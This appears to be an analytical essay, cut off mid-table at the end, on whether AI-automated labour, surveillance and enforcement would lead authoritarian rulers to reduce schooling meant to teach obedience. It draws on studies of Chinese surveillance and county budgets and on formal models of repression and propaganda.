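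Gulf rulers also need people to fight and keep order, and patriotic lessons are useful to a ruler who is about to ask them to risk their lives. Saudi Arabia has budgeted about 263 billion riyals for its military in 2027, more than for education, and was exchanging attacks with Yemen's Houthi movement when it announced the budget. The UAE has military conscription, which Jones discusses in CSIS's *National Service and the "Entitled Patriot"* as part of the same effort to remake citizens. A former teacher who worked in the UAE from 2009 to 2013 writes in New Lines Magazine's *What I Taught in the Emirates and What It Taught Me* that the schools promoted a nationalism under which young Emiratis were later sent to distant battlefields.

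Both differences give Gulf rulers reasons to fund schools, and a ruler with automated factories and an automated army would not have those reasons. Such a ruler would therefore probably spend less on schools than Gulf rulers do now.

The Gulf economies also still depend heavily on human work, though foreigners do most of it. In an AI economy, machines would do that work, and citizens could not gain bargaining power by learning to do it themselves.

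### How the threat of revolt changes

Strikes are powerful because they cost employers and the state money. If machines do the work, factories will keep running even when people strike. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that democracy and the welfare state depend on the power to strike. Industry brought workers together in cities and made it worthwhile to teach them to read, and both changes made it easier to organise strikes for political rights. To show what people might need instead, they discuss giving each citizen some valuable machinery that its owner could switch off. They admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would carry immense risks.

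Citizens whose work is not needed can no longer threaten a ruler by striking, but they can still do so in other ways. Korinek warns that mass job losses could bring economic insecurity, take away a source of purpose and lead to unrest. People without jobs also have more time to protest, and no employer who might sack them for it. The revolts that frightened the rulers in Paglayan's history were mostly violent uprisings, which do not depend on the value of anyone's labour. A ruler might therefore face fewer strikes but more riots, or attacks on power lines and data centres.

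On the other hand, people without wages would depend heavily on whoever paid them an income. In the Hungarian town described earlier, the mayor could threaten only those on a public-works scheme. A government that paid nearly everyone's living costs could make the same threat to the whole population. This would make co-optation a much stronger tool and might leave less for schools to do. But the payments would also give people one obvious thing to fight over, and cutting them for millions of people at once could start a revolt.

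Rulers have often accepted the risk that educated people will organise against them, because they needed skilled workers. Without that need, schooling might start to look more dangerous to them. Eibl and Hertog make a related point about oil states, where welfare brings the ruler a smaller economic return and may still modernise society in ways the ruler doesn't want.

### How repression becomes cheaper

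When repression stops people from working, it costs the ruler revenue. The loss is *t* × *y* × *n*, where *n* is the number of people kept from work, *y* is what each would have produced, and *t* is the share of output the state takes. For example, a curfew that keeps a million people at home for a month costs the ruler $500 million if each would have produced $2,000 and the state takes a quarter. If machines do nearly everything and each person's work adds only $20, the loss is $5 million.

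When citizens' work is not needed, the cost of repressing whole districts or groups falls far more than the cost of targeted repression. Imprisoning a hundred organisers in the first economy would cost the ruler only $50,000 a month in lost output, which was never much of a reason to leave them alone.

A ruler who can easily lock down a city has less need to indoctrinate the people who live there. But if those people are also angrier than before, the ruler may have more need to persuade them. Which effect is larger would depend on how generously the state supported people without work, and can't be predicted from economic theory.

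Repression also has drawbacks for rulers besides lost output. Violence could still leave people hostile to the regime for decades, and enforcing a curfew would still require loyal police and soldiers unless machines took over that work too.

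## What automated surveillance and enforcement can and cannot replace

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, thought that every ruler depends on the loyalty of armed people. He argued that because the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, rulers are supported only by people's beliefs that the government benefits them and has a right to rule. If he was right, every ruler has some reason to care what people learn to believe. Machines that enforce order might make him wrong. The evidence on how far they have done so comes mostly from studies of digital surveillance, many of them about China, and from a formal model of how rulers and their opponents respond to new technology.

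### Hume's argument

Hume's reasoning has four steps:

1. The governed greatly outnumber their rulers, so force is on their side.
2. A ruler's own bodily strength reaches only a little way, so any further force has to come from other people.
3. Other people lend their force because they think the government serves their interests or has a right to power, or because they expect everyone else to obey.
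4. Government therefore rests on opinion.

Hume allowed that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects "like brute beasts", against their will, but he thought even these rulers had to lead their own guards by opinion. Ruling by fear also depends on opinion, because people fear a tyrant only if they expect others to carry out the tyrant's orders.

If automated enforcement machines followed orders, a ruler could use force far away without persuading anyone to help, and the number of opponents would matter much less. But if the machines still needed people to run them, Hume's argument would apply to those people. The ruler would have to persuade them, though they might be far fewer than an army.

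How close AI is to enforcing order depends on the task. Enforcement involves noticing disobedience, predicting it, stopping or punishing it, and commanding the people who do these things.

### Noticing disobedience

Automation has made the most progress in monitoring people. At its peak the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more than 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers, according to Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*. China had 350 million surveillance cameras in 2018, or one for every 4.1 people, and its citizens supply much more information through their phones.

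*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, scanning posts, flagging possible violations and deleting banned material within seconds. But when Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they found that companies still wanted people for their cultural and political judgement. The researchers expect better technology to reduce that need. The government is also developing language models to monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because most commercial models handle these languages poorly.

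Other governments use similar tools. Russia's Oculus project automatically detects banned text and monitors the people who share it, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026). During recent youth protests in India over leaked exam papers, police scanned the crowds from vans with 360-degree cameras and used facial recognition to flag faces that matched police databases. Activists are challenging the practice in court, as the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12* reports.

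### Predicting disobedience

Prediction is harder because the system has to pick out people who haven't done anything yet. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that is 99 percent accurate in a population where one person in ten thousand is a real threat. In a city of a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The police could raise the threshold for suspicion, but then they would miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove this trade-off.

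The trade-off may be permanent, but its size depends on the error rate. A system that flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would raise about ten false alarms in the same city. Nobody knows whether political behaviour is predictable enough to allow that accuracy. A ruler could also use a crude first list to decide whom to watch more closely, and machines would make that second check cheap too.

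People also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or move to private chats. When repression makes people hide their views, AI has less useful information to learn from, which Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* calls the "authoritarian data problem". Yang tested this with data on Chinese censorship. AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The abstract also reports that accuracy fell further in crises, when people showed what they really thought and a ruler would most need the system to work.

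Adding more data did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also suggests that censors could learn from political posts on X or Facebook, though with limits. Yang's experiment is at least three years old, and newer language models may interpret coded speech better, but they still can't learn much from people who say nothing.

### Stopping and punishing it

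Machines can easily stop an act that has to pass through a computer. During the pandemic, China gave people a coloured health code on their phones, and a red code could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. In 2022, when people in Henan province wanted to protest over a scandal at rural banks, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them. The officials could block a journey without sending police to find each traveller, but people still had to decide whose codes to change.

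Courts and prisons are also adopting AI. Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese government is pushing courts to use it to draft routine paperwork and recommend judgements and sentences. This may speed up punishment, but it doesn't replace the people who make arrests.

Physical force still comes mainly from people. After the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke its rules on covering their hair and bodies, but many women kept breaking them. In January 2026 millions joined protests across all 31 provinces, and the cameras did not prevent them. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. The regime could not have kept order that month if most of its armed forces had stayed at home.

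### Commanding the people who enforce

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Truex quotes the argument that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. AI-enabled autocracies would not have those limits. So far, though, governments have used AI more to supervise their agents than to replace them.

China's grid workers monitor households and settle disputes in their neighbourhoods. Many cities now make them carry phones that track their movements and upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. The sociologist Han Zhang and his team used 51,611 government contracts to study this practice and found significantly fewer protests in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*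 (2026). If the effect is real, a state can make its existing agents much more effective by monitoring them.

In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) explains why the agents are still useful. In many neighbourhoods they start each month with ten points. They lose one for failing to keep proper patrol records or visit people the state considers a threat, and up to five for letting complaints turn into collective action. Guo found that both agents and cameras reduced protests, but only adding agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest. Agents know the residents and can promise help to one and threaten another. A conversational AI might be able to do some of this, but Guo compared the agents only with cameras.

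A government can use tracking to check that a guard is at his post, but not to find out whether he would fire on a crowd. Surveillance may still reduce how often he faces that choice. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that digital tools give protesters fewer opportunities to win over regime loyalists. If police stop a march by arresting its organisers beforehand, the guard never has to decide whether to fire on neighbours who would have joined it.

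### What facial recognition did to unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested in *AI-tocracy* whether an earlier generation of these tools worked. They combined reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police purchases. After a quarter with more unrest, police bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras, even when chance variations in the weather caused the unrest. This suggests that unrest itself led to the purchases.

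The effect on later unrest was harder to measure because police bought most where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared places when the weather made unrest more likely. The same weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras together reduced it by half, while cameras alone made no difference.

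Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect on unrest, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better government in places that buy new technology. Past unrest didn't explain the result either. But the police didn't buy the technology at random, and the main estimate is only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis.

A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the idea that AI can do some of the work of patrol officers while people are still needed to analyse what it finds. The results cover only new hiring, so they don't show how much the whole force shrank. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

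A conference paper from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, offers similar evidence from much more data. It links 136,330 protests to cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where there were many cameras. Cameras alone suppressed protests only within about 200 metres, and may have moved some of them a short distance away. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they protest, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. These are associations, but they support the view that AI is most useful to a ruler for targeted repression. Better information about individuals may also change how much a ruler spends on co-optation, as Xu (2020) argues.

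### Why better technology leads to more prevention

Protesters can use new technology too. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model in which technology helps both sides. The government decides how much effort to put into preventive repression, such as surveillance and censorship, to stop opponents from organising. At the same time, the opposition decides how hard to try to organise. The chance that the government falls is:

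(1 − *S*) × *G*

*S* is the chance that the government stops the opposition before it can organise, and it rises with the government's effort. *G* is the chance that the opposition succeeds if it isn't stopped, and it rises with the opposition's effort. Effort is a burden on both sides, and better technology reduces it for both.

In this model, better technology always leads to more preventive repression, for two reasons. Repression becomes cheaper, and the government expects its opponents to find organising easier, so it tries harder to stop them first. Because of the second reason, the government represses more even if the technology helps only the opposition. Opponents may organise more because it is easier, or give up because they expect the government to stop them.

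More prevention doesn't always make the government safer. Dragu and Lupu give a simple example in which the government's chance of falling is *t*/(1 + *t*²)², where *t* is the level of technology. The risk rises to about 32 percent when *t* is 0.58, then falls to 25 percent when *t* is 1 and 3 percent when *t* is 3, because early improvements help the opposition more and later ones help the government. If technology helps only the government, the risk falls from the start. The numbers don't correspond to real technologies, so we can't use them to tell which side of the peak a country is on.

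The model also suggests that a country could look less violent as its government's control tightens, because police don't shoot protesters when there are no protests. But it leaves out two things that matter for schooling. Dragu and Lupu treat disobedient agents as one of the costs of repression, so the army in their model can't change sides and overthrow the ruler. They also assume that the opposition always wants the government to fall, so schools and propaganda can't change what it wants.

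### How people respond to surveillance

People in China accept some kinds of surveillance much more readily than others. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, asked 2,133 internet users to rate their support for different kinds on a scale from 1 to 4. Cameras in public places scored about 3.35, tracking phone locations 2.7, and monitoring what people do on their phones 2.2. Chen and Zhan told some participants that the state uses such tools to monitor citizens and suppress dissent. This reduced their average support for public cameras by 4 percent and for monitoring phone use by 12.6 percent.

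Most of the participants were young, and people who say in a survey that they oppose something may not resist it. Governments can also make surveillance more popular. In Guo's experiment, a message about how surveillance helps care for children and the elderly raised support by nearly one point on a seven-point scale.

Digital surveillance may also cause less resentment than surveillance by human informers. Xu gave more than 500 students at two Chinese universities different information about surveillance on campus. Reading about human informers reduced their trust in other people and their belief in the regime's legitimacy. Reading about digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no clear effect on perceived legitimacy, but it discouraged them from protesting just as much. This is consistent with Chen and Zhan, since people might dislike software that reads their messages and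 still prefer it to a roommate who reports on them.

Xu's analysis suggests that surveillance discouraged protest partly by making students expect fewer others to join, which is close to Hume's point about fear. Such expectations can change quickly.

In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict pandemic controls, protests broke out in several Chinese cities. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the government struggled to contain such widely shared anger with a surveillance system designed to identify individuals. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules, although the authorities detained or pressured some protesters.

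A ruler may fail to see such anger coming because frightened people pretend to be content. One solution is to let people complain but stop them from organising, and Dragu and Lupu suggest that China uses the internet this way. That gives the ruler better information, but only while people believe it is safe to complain.

### Who controls the machines

Automated systems also depend on people who may have their own aims. In Henan, local officials seem to have used a public health system to protect themselves from a banking scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that officials may hide alerts when their superiors want stability, or exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have a reason to overstate how well the systems work.

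A ruler can limit misuse of surveillance data by restricting access to it. Police officers in one southern Chinese city told Chen and Zhan that they needed permission from a provincial command centre to see data from WeChat, the messaging app, while city authorities could approve location tracking. Such rules make it harder for junior officers to misuse the data, but they give more power to whoever grants permission. The Chinese state also relies on private suppliers such as iFlyTek, which Ryan and colleagues identify as a major provider of language-model systems for the country's police, courts and prisons.

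Replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs, but make each person's loyalty more important. A soldier who refuses to fire takes one gun out of action, while an engineer with the right access might disable thousands of machines or turn them against the ruler. A ruler would have good reason to choose these engineers carefully and teach them loyalty. If AI systems also did the engineers' work, the ruler would still depend on those systems following orders, and on nobody else being able to change the orders.

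## The argument that enforcement makes schooling for obedience redundant

Suppose a ruler solved the problem of who controls the machines, so that automated enforcement worked and took orders from nobody else. The simplest forecast is that schooling for obedience would then wither, because the ruler would be paying teachers for something the machines already delivered. The argument has three premises:

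1. Rulers fund schools for control only because force is absent or unreliable most of the time.
2. Automated enforcement makes force present and reliable nearly all the time.
3. Rulers stop paying for expensive tools that they no longer need.

If all three premises hold, rulers no longer have any reason to fund schools for control, though they could still fund them to win votes, teach skills or build national identity. The first premise comes almost directly from Paglayan's historical theory. The second is a forecast about technology, which her theory does not cover, and the third also goes well beyond her theory. Formal models support parts of the argument, and a study of Chinese counties comes closest to testing it.

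### How well the first two premises hold up

In Paglayan's theory, mass violence turns rulers towards schools by convincing them that repression and concessions are not enough. Paglayan argues that repression and concessions can restore order in the short term, while schools are a way to prevent a revolt in the next generation. A ruler therefore needs schools to keep order only if the quicker tools are likely to fail again. Felbiger's advice to Frederick II rests on the same assumption, since he recommended willing obedience for situations in which nobody was there to force people. If such situations became rare, there would be much less reason to follow his advice.

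Chile's government behaved roughly as the first premise predicts. After the 1859 civil war, it added few schools in the provinces where it had easily defeated the rebels. Rebellion seems to have given it little extra reason to build schools where repression worked. But this evidence doesn't show whether a government would close schools it already has.

The word "only" makes the first premise stronger than the history supports. Prussian lessons taught that resisting authority led to eternal damnation, and a devout king might have wanted children to learn that even if none of them could ever have rebelled. In the 1970s, Suharto's army-backed dictatorship in Indonesia greatly expanded primary schooling to teach unquestioning respect for authority. The regime still saw a use for schools despite having plenty of soldiers, although soldiers can't be everywhere.

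Some scholars doubt that disorder did much to make countries build schools. Paglayan quotes Boli, Ramirez and Meyer, who argued in 1985 that elites facing disorder relied on plain repression and found it unthinkable to give the disorderly classes more education. On their view, countries built schools to copy an international model of a successful nation. If they are right, control was always a small motive, and better enforcement would remove little of the reason to fund schools. Paglayan's finding that enrolment grew after civil wars counts against them, but she accepts that the idea of mass schooling had to spread before frightened rulers could act on it.

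The second premise isn't true yet, since machines still notice disobedience far better than they stop it.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much enforcement would have to improve before schools stopped being worth their cost to a ruler who cared only about control.

Take the children who start school in a single year. Without schooling, *N* of them would grow up willing to rebel, and schooling wins over a share *d* of these. The ruler stops each would-be rebel with probability *q*, at a cost of *k*. A rebel whom the ruler fails to stop does harm worth *L*. On average, then, each would-be rebel costs the ruler:

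*L*(1 − *q*) + *kq*

Schooling saves the ruler this amount for each of the *N* × *d* people it wins over. If *C* is the cost of schooling the whole cohort, schooling pays for itself as a means of control only when:

*N* × *d* × [*L*(1 − *q*) + *kq*] > *C*

Suppose there are 100,000 would-be rebels and schooling wins over 20,000 of them. A rebel who isn't stopped does $1 million of harm, and stopping one costs $10,000. Schooling a cohort of a million children at $10,000 each costs $10 billion.

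| Chance of stopping a rebel (*q*) | Harm avoided by schooling | Enforcement costs avoided | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $14 billion | $60 million | $14.06 billion |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $100 million | $10.1 billion |
| 0.9 | $2 billion | $180 million | $2.18 billion |
| 0.99 | $200 million | $198 million | $398 million |
| 1 | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |

A ruler who can stop only 30 percent of rebels gets $14.06 billion of benefit from schooling and funds it. A ruler who can stop 99 percent gets $398 million, about 4 percent of what schooling costs, and does not fund it. With these numbers, schooling stops being worth its cost once the ruler can stop just over half of all rebels, so enforcement could end the funding without being close to perfect.

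Even if the ruler stopped every rebel, however, schooling would still save $200 million, because each person it won over would be one fewer to stop. The benefit approaches zero only if stopping people is also nearly free. A ruler with perfect but costly enforcement might therefore still pay for schooling if *C* were much lower.

For a ruler who stops 99 percent of rebels, schooling would pay for itself again if stopping each one cost about $500,000, or if each one who got through did about $49 million of harm on average. The second is easier to imagine because, although most rebels would do far less damage than that, one who blacked out a city or set off a revolution could do enough to raise the average.

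The quantities in the formula may also affect one another. Catching more rebels usually means flagging more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that letting software act on its own multiplies the consequences of small error rates, while making officials check every alert creates a backlog. Raising *q* may therefore raise *k*. It may also raise *N*, because people who learn that obeying doesn't keep them safe have less reason to obey. With these numbers, though, angering people wouldn't be enough to make schools worthwhile, because a ruler who stops 99 percent of rebels would need to face 2.5 million of them, and the cohort has only a million people. The calculation also treats *d* as fixed, although in the model behind *The Dictator's Dilemma* harsher punishment makes persuasion more effective.

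Timing makes the decision harder than the formula suggests. The ruler pays for schooling now, but its value depends on *q* when the children are adults. Suppose the ruler thinks that enforcement will by then stop either 30 percent or 99 percent of rebels. On average, schooling is worth its cost only if the chance of the 30 percent outcome is above about 70 percent. A ruler who saw a one-in-three chance of reliable machines would therefore stop paying for schooling before the machines existed. A ruler who cared above all about not being overthrown would keep paying for longer.

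### A model in which repression replaces the other tools

The calculation gives the ruler only one decision, whether to fund schools, whereas Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, modelled a ruler who chooses among several tools. The ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite knows which, but everyone else has to judge from their own living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite tells them through independent media. If the public decides that the ruler is incompetent, it revolts. An incompetent ruler can make propaganda more convincing, censor the media, buy the elite's silence or equip the police to put down protests. All of these use money that would otherwise raise living standards, so heavy spending on them also gives people a reason to suspect incompetence.

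In this model propaganda is a complement of both censorship and buying off the elite, because a claim is more convincing when nobody contradicts it. Repression of protests is a substitute for all the other tools. To see why, let *θ* be the chance that a new ruler would be competent, and *K* the cost to citizens of a revolution. The public tolerates the present ruler as long as it thinks the chance that the ruler is competent is at least:

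*θ* − *K*

For example, if *θ* is 0.5 and *K* is 0.3, people tolerate a ruler they think is at least 20 percent likely to be competent, so the ruler still has to persuade them of that much. If better-equipped police raise *K* to 0.5, people tolerate even a ruler they know to be incompetent, so the ruler gains nothing by persuading them.

Guriev and Treisman assume that no ruler can afford to raise *K* that far. If a ruler could, they explain, the ruler would always do so and "would never use other instruments", because the public would never have a reason to revolt. The redundancy argument is in effect a prediction that automated enforcement will make this assumption false.

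Improvements short of that point have less predictable effects. A ruler who can survive on propaganda and bribes spends nothing on repressing protesters, because the other tools achieve more for the same money. But if the elite has become too expensive to bribe, some repression can make its members less interested in a change of regime. They then accept smaller bribes, which leaves more money for propaganda. As the machines improved, a ruler might therefore spend more on propaganda for a while, and abandon it only once revolt had become hopeless.

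The assumption that full deterrence costs too much makes sense when the ruler relies on people to use force. Guriev and Treisman point out that security services may split or disobey when ordered to crush opposition, and that violence can drive away entrepreneurs and investors. In a 2016 draft, they cite research on 46 occasions between 1989 and 2011 when a government responded violently to an unarmed protest and more than 25 people died. In 30 percent of these cases the crackdown led more people to mobilise, and in 17 percent members of the security forces defected.

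Reliable machines would not defect. If the economy didn't need citizens' work, losing entrepreneurs would matter less. But people who saw machines kill protesters could still become angrier, so automation would remove only some of the reasons crackdowns fail.

The model does not include schools. Its propaganda tells adults that the ruler is doing a good job, which Guriev and Treisman contrast with older dictators' attempts to remake people's values. A ruler might stop caring about approval ratings and still want children to grow up believing in the regime. The model also covers only mass uprisings, though Guriev and Treisman note that coups remove authoritarian leaders more often. Machines that make protest hopeless do not necessarily protect a ruler from the rest of the government.

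In later versions of the theory, rulers have a reason to want fewer educated people. Guriev and Treisman (2020) argue in *A theory of informational autocracy* that rulers who manipulate information replace openly violent ones once the informed elite is large enough, but give way to democracy when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor. Their *Information Autocrats* attributes much of the move away from violence to the spread of higher education, which makes people harder to control by crude repression. In the Gallup World Poll, highly educated people in authoritarian states tend to be more critical of their government than other citizens, while in democracies they are more likely to approve of it.

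A ruler who no longer needed graduates might therefore want to close universities, both to limit the informed elite and to save money. The case for closing primary schools is weaker, because few people join that elite with only a primary education.

### What Chinese counties cut

If better enforcement replaces other tools of control, governments should spend less on those tools once police surveillance improves. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties and urban districts.

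In Xu's theory, people who oppose a dictatorship tend to hide it, so the police can't easily tell radicals from moderates who are only mildly discontented. The government can instead give everyone benefits such as welfare. These don't win over the radicals, but they satisfy enough moderates to leave the radicals without a following. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them costs less than giving everyone benefits.

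Xu studied a surveillance system called the Golden Shield. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and its software searched websites for signs of unrest. If someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, had completed this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu used data from 1994 to 2007 to compare how county budgets changed in the two groups.

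Counties with the completed system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security than other counties, depending on the method. When Xu estimated the effect on several budgets together, security spending per county was about 29 million yuan higher than in other counties, while welfare spending was about 31 million lower and farm spending about 10 million lower. Welfare spending still grew in counties where the police had the new system, but more slowly than elsewhere.

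Counties' other budgets fell behind by more than security spending gained. The cost of more police, which Xu considered as an explanation, therefore can't fully account for the shortfall.

Xu found no detectable change in education spending. The estimate was a relative cut of about 4.3 million yuan per county, with a standard error of 11.9 million, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a cut of about 28 million yuan to an increase of about 19 million. Xu's data do not show that surveillance reduced school spending, but they can't rule out a cut almost as large as the one in welfare.

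The estimates for pupil numbers are more precise. Xu also studied a second phase of the Golden Shield, which brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties and districts, using data from 2006 to 2017. Relative to other places, political arrests there almost doubled, while hospital beds and grain production fell. The number of primary pupils rose by 0.6 percent and the number of middle-school pupils by 0.1 percent on the same comparison, though both differences could easily be due to chance. The data are hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than 1 percent in primary pupils. But the law required children to attend school, and a county can keep its pupils while spending less on each.

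Xu counted school places among the benefits that governments use to discourage protest, so the theory predicts that they should have fallen behind along with welfare. Schooling may differ because its effects come later. Welfare and the arrest of organisers both prevent protest now, whereas schools trained workers for a growing economy and taught politics to people who would be adults in ten years, and a better police database did neither. This explanation fits the results, but a county's total education budget doesn't show its spending on political teaching, so the study is only indirect evidence about the control motive.

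Counties also had limited freedom to cut school spending. *Rural Taxation Reforms and Compulsory Education Finance in China* explains that the central government made them responsible for rural compulsory education in 2001. In early 2006 they had to fund nine years of schooling but lacked the money to do it properly, according to *Central Government to Spend More on Rural Compulsory Education, Regulate Fees* (2006), a notice from the CECC, a US government commission on China.

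A new national law took effect that September, in the middle of the two years, 2006 and 2007, on which Xu's spending results depend. The law, as given in English in China Daily's *Compulsory Education Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), required governments to increase school funding faster than their regular revenue and list it separately in their budgets, and barred them from diverting it to other uses. Officials who seriously failed to provide the money could face sanctions.

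Beijing also started to share the cost. It set a minimum for each rural pupil's running costs, and paid 80 percent of it in western counties from 2006 and 60 percent in central counties from 2007. Ding, Lu and Ye, in *Intergovernmental transfer under heterogeneous accountabilities*, used the difference between the two regions to measure the grants' effect. The school budgets that Beijing monitored rose by 130 to 190 yuan per pupil. But counties also funded schools from accounts they did not have to report, and spending from these fell by nearly as much. Counties were willing to cut school funding that their superiors did not monitor. If Xu's education figures leave out those accounts, they could miss such cuts.

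Meanwhile, the central government was spending more on both surveillance and schools. It paid for most of the Golden Shield and also backed compulsory education with new money and a new law. It doesn't seem to have seen the two as alternatives, although it still needed skilled workers and its surveillance was far from automated enforcement.

Two years is also a short time to look for changes in school spending, since a county can't quickly dismiss teachers or sell buildings. And the Golden Shield still relied on police officers to stop the people it found. Nobody knows how much it raised the chance of stopping a would-be rebel. In the illustration above, a rise from 30 to 40 percent would still leave schools worth funding. The effect on arrests had also disappeared by 2017, when the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than other places. Xu suggests this may be because the police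 had already caught most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

### Whether rulers drop tools they no longer need

Paglayan's theory explains why rulers expand schooling, but the third premise depends on why they keep it, which the theory does not explain. In peacetime, elites saw no need to add schools to methods that already seemed to work. In a country that already has schools, the same reasoning favors keeping them, because they are among the methods that seem to work. A ruler whose country is calm can't tell whether the cameras or the schools are keeping order. If the ruler closed the schools to find out, the result would take fifteen years to appear, and if it was bad, it would be too late to school the generation that had grown up in the meantime.

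Paglayan's enrolment figures show that school expansion can long outlast the emergency that started it. Of the 23 civil wars she studied, 15 began and ended within a single year, but the extra growth in enrolment continued for two decades. Elites may have stayed frightened for all that time, or school systems, once started, may have kept growing for other reasons.

One such reason is that a school system creates people with a stake in it. Chile's 1860 law abolished fees in public schools, required teachers to train in state institutions and set up a national inspectorate. France's 1833 law let the central government impose new taxes on towns that did not raise money for schools. Governments introduced these measures to get schools built and to control what happened in them, but the measures also gave teachers and inspectors jobs to defend and parents a free service they would miss.

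Such people can resist cuts better when they have more power over whoever makes the decision. Ding and colleagues found that Chinese counties with relatively more public employees did not cut their own spending on rural primary schools when Beijing's grants arrived, so total spending rose. Counties with larger rural populations spent less. The researchers think this is because public employees know how good the local schools are and can damage local leaders' careers, while ordinary villagers have no way to punish those leaders.

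Automated enforcement would weaken this kind of resistance. The machines would be there to prevent events like teachers' strikes and parents' marches, and if AI did the work of government, fewer public employees would be left to complain. Inertia that depends on popular pressure therefore can't be relied on to save schools in such a state.

Even so, a ruler who could crush any objection might prefer not to provoke one. Ding and colleagues cite research finding that the 2006 reform made rural parents trust the central government more, apparently because they had heard about the policy, not because they had benefited from it. A ruler who keeps schools open can get this goodwill from parents who expect little of the schools. Closing the schools would risk that goodwill and leave millions of children with nowhere to go during the day.

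Some rulers also fund schools for reasons that have little to do with disorder. *All that is left is all that matters* (2025) found that authoritarian regimes that justify their rule with a left-wing ideology tended to spend more on health and education, while multiparty elections and the size of the group supporting the regime made no difference. A government that claims to rule on behalf of the poor would undermine that claim by closing their schools, even if AI could keep order without them. If Boli, Ramirez and Meyer are right that countries built schools to look like successful nations, better policing gives those countries no reason to stop funding them.

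A ruler who has lost interest in teaching obedience would therefore probably neglect schools before closing them. It would be easier to let school budgets grow more slowly than prices, leave teaching posts empty and stop checking what happens in lessons, much as Chinese counties cut the money that nobody was monitoring.

The ruler would also need a reason to scrutinize the school budget. A fiscal crisis could provide one, as civil wars once gave rulers a reason to build schools. But if machines had made the state very rich, schools might cost too small a share of its income for anyone to bother closing them.

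## The argument that enforcement makes indoctrination more useful

People who expect to be punished for opposing a ruler may also be easier to persuade. If so, better enforcement would make political teaching more effective, and a ruler might want more of it. That would weaken the redundancy argument, which assumes that schools win over the same share of would-be rebels however good AI enforcement becomes. The main support comes from formal models of propaganda. The evidence from real governments is thinner, and consists of a study of digital repression in dictatorships and a few places where surveillance and political schooling have grown together.

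### How punishment makes persuasion easier

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Arda Gitmez and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler who wants as few people as possible to oppose the regime. The ruler may be good or bad for citizens, who start with different opinions about which. The ruler first decides how harshly to punish opponents, then sets how biased the media will be by passing laws and appointing editors. The media always praise a good ruler and sometimes praise a bad one. The more often they praise a bad ruler, the higher the level of propaganda. Citizens, who know how biased the media are, hear the media's report and then decide whether to oppose the ruler.

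A citizen supports the ruler if she thinks the chance that the ruler is good is at least:

*p* − *r*

Here *p* measures how inclined citizens are to oppose the ruler, and *r* is the punishment they expect if they do. When punishment is harsher, a citizen on the point of opposing the ruler needs less convincing not to, so the media can praise a bad ruler more often without losing that citizen's support. More frequent praise is less credible, but it no longer needs to be as credible. Gitmez and Sonin therefore find that when repression gets easier, the ruler uses more repression and propaganda.

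Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.6 and that one citizen starts out thinking 20 in every 100 rulers are good. If *r* is 0.1, she supports a ruler only if she thinks the ruler is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The media can then praise the 20 good rulers and 20 of the 80 bad ones and keep her support, because half of the rulers they praise are good. If *r* rises to 0.2, she needs only 40 percent, so the media can praise 30 of the bad rulers.

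The model doesn't include schools, but they could affect citizens' starting beliefs. The table shows how often a bad ruler can get this citizen's support if her starting belief is 20 percent, and if schooling has raised it to 30 percent.

| Punishment (*r*) | Belief she needs | Support without schooling | Support with schooling | Gain from schooling |
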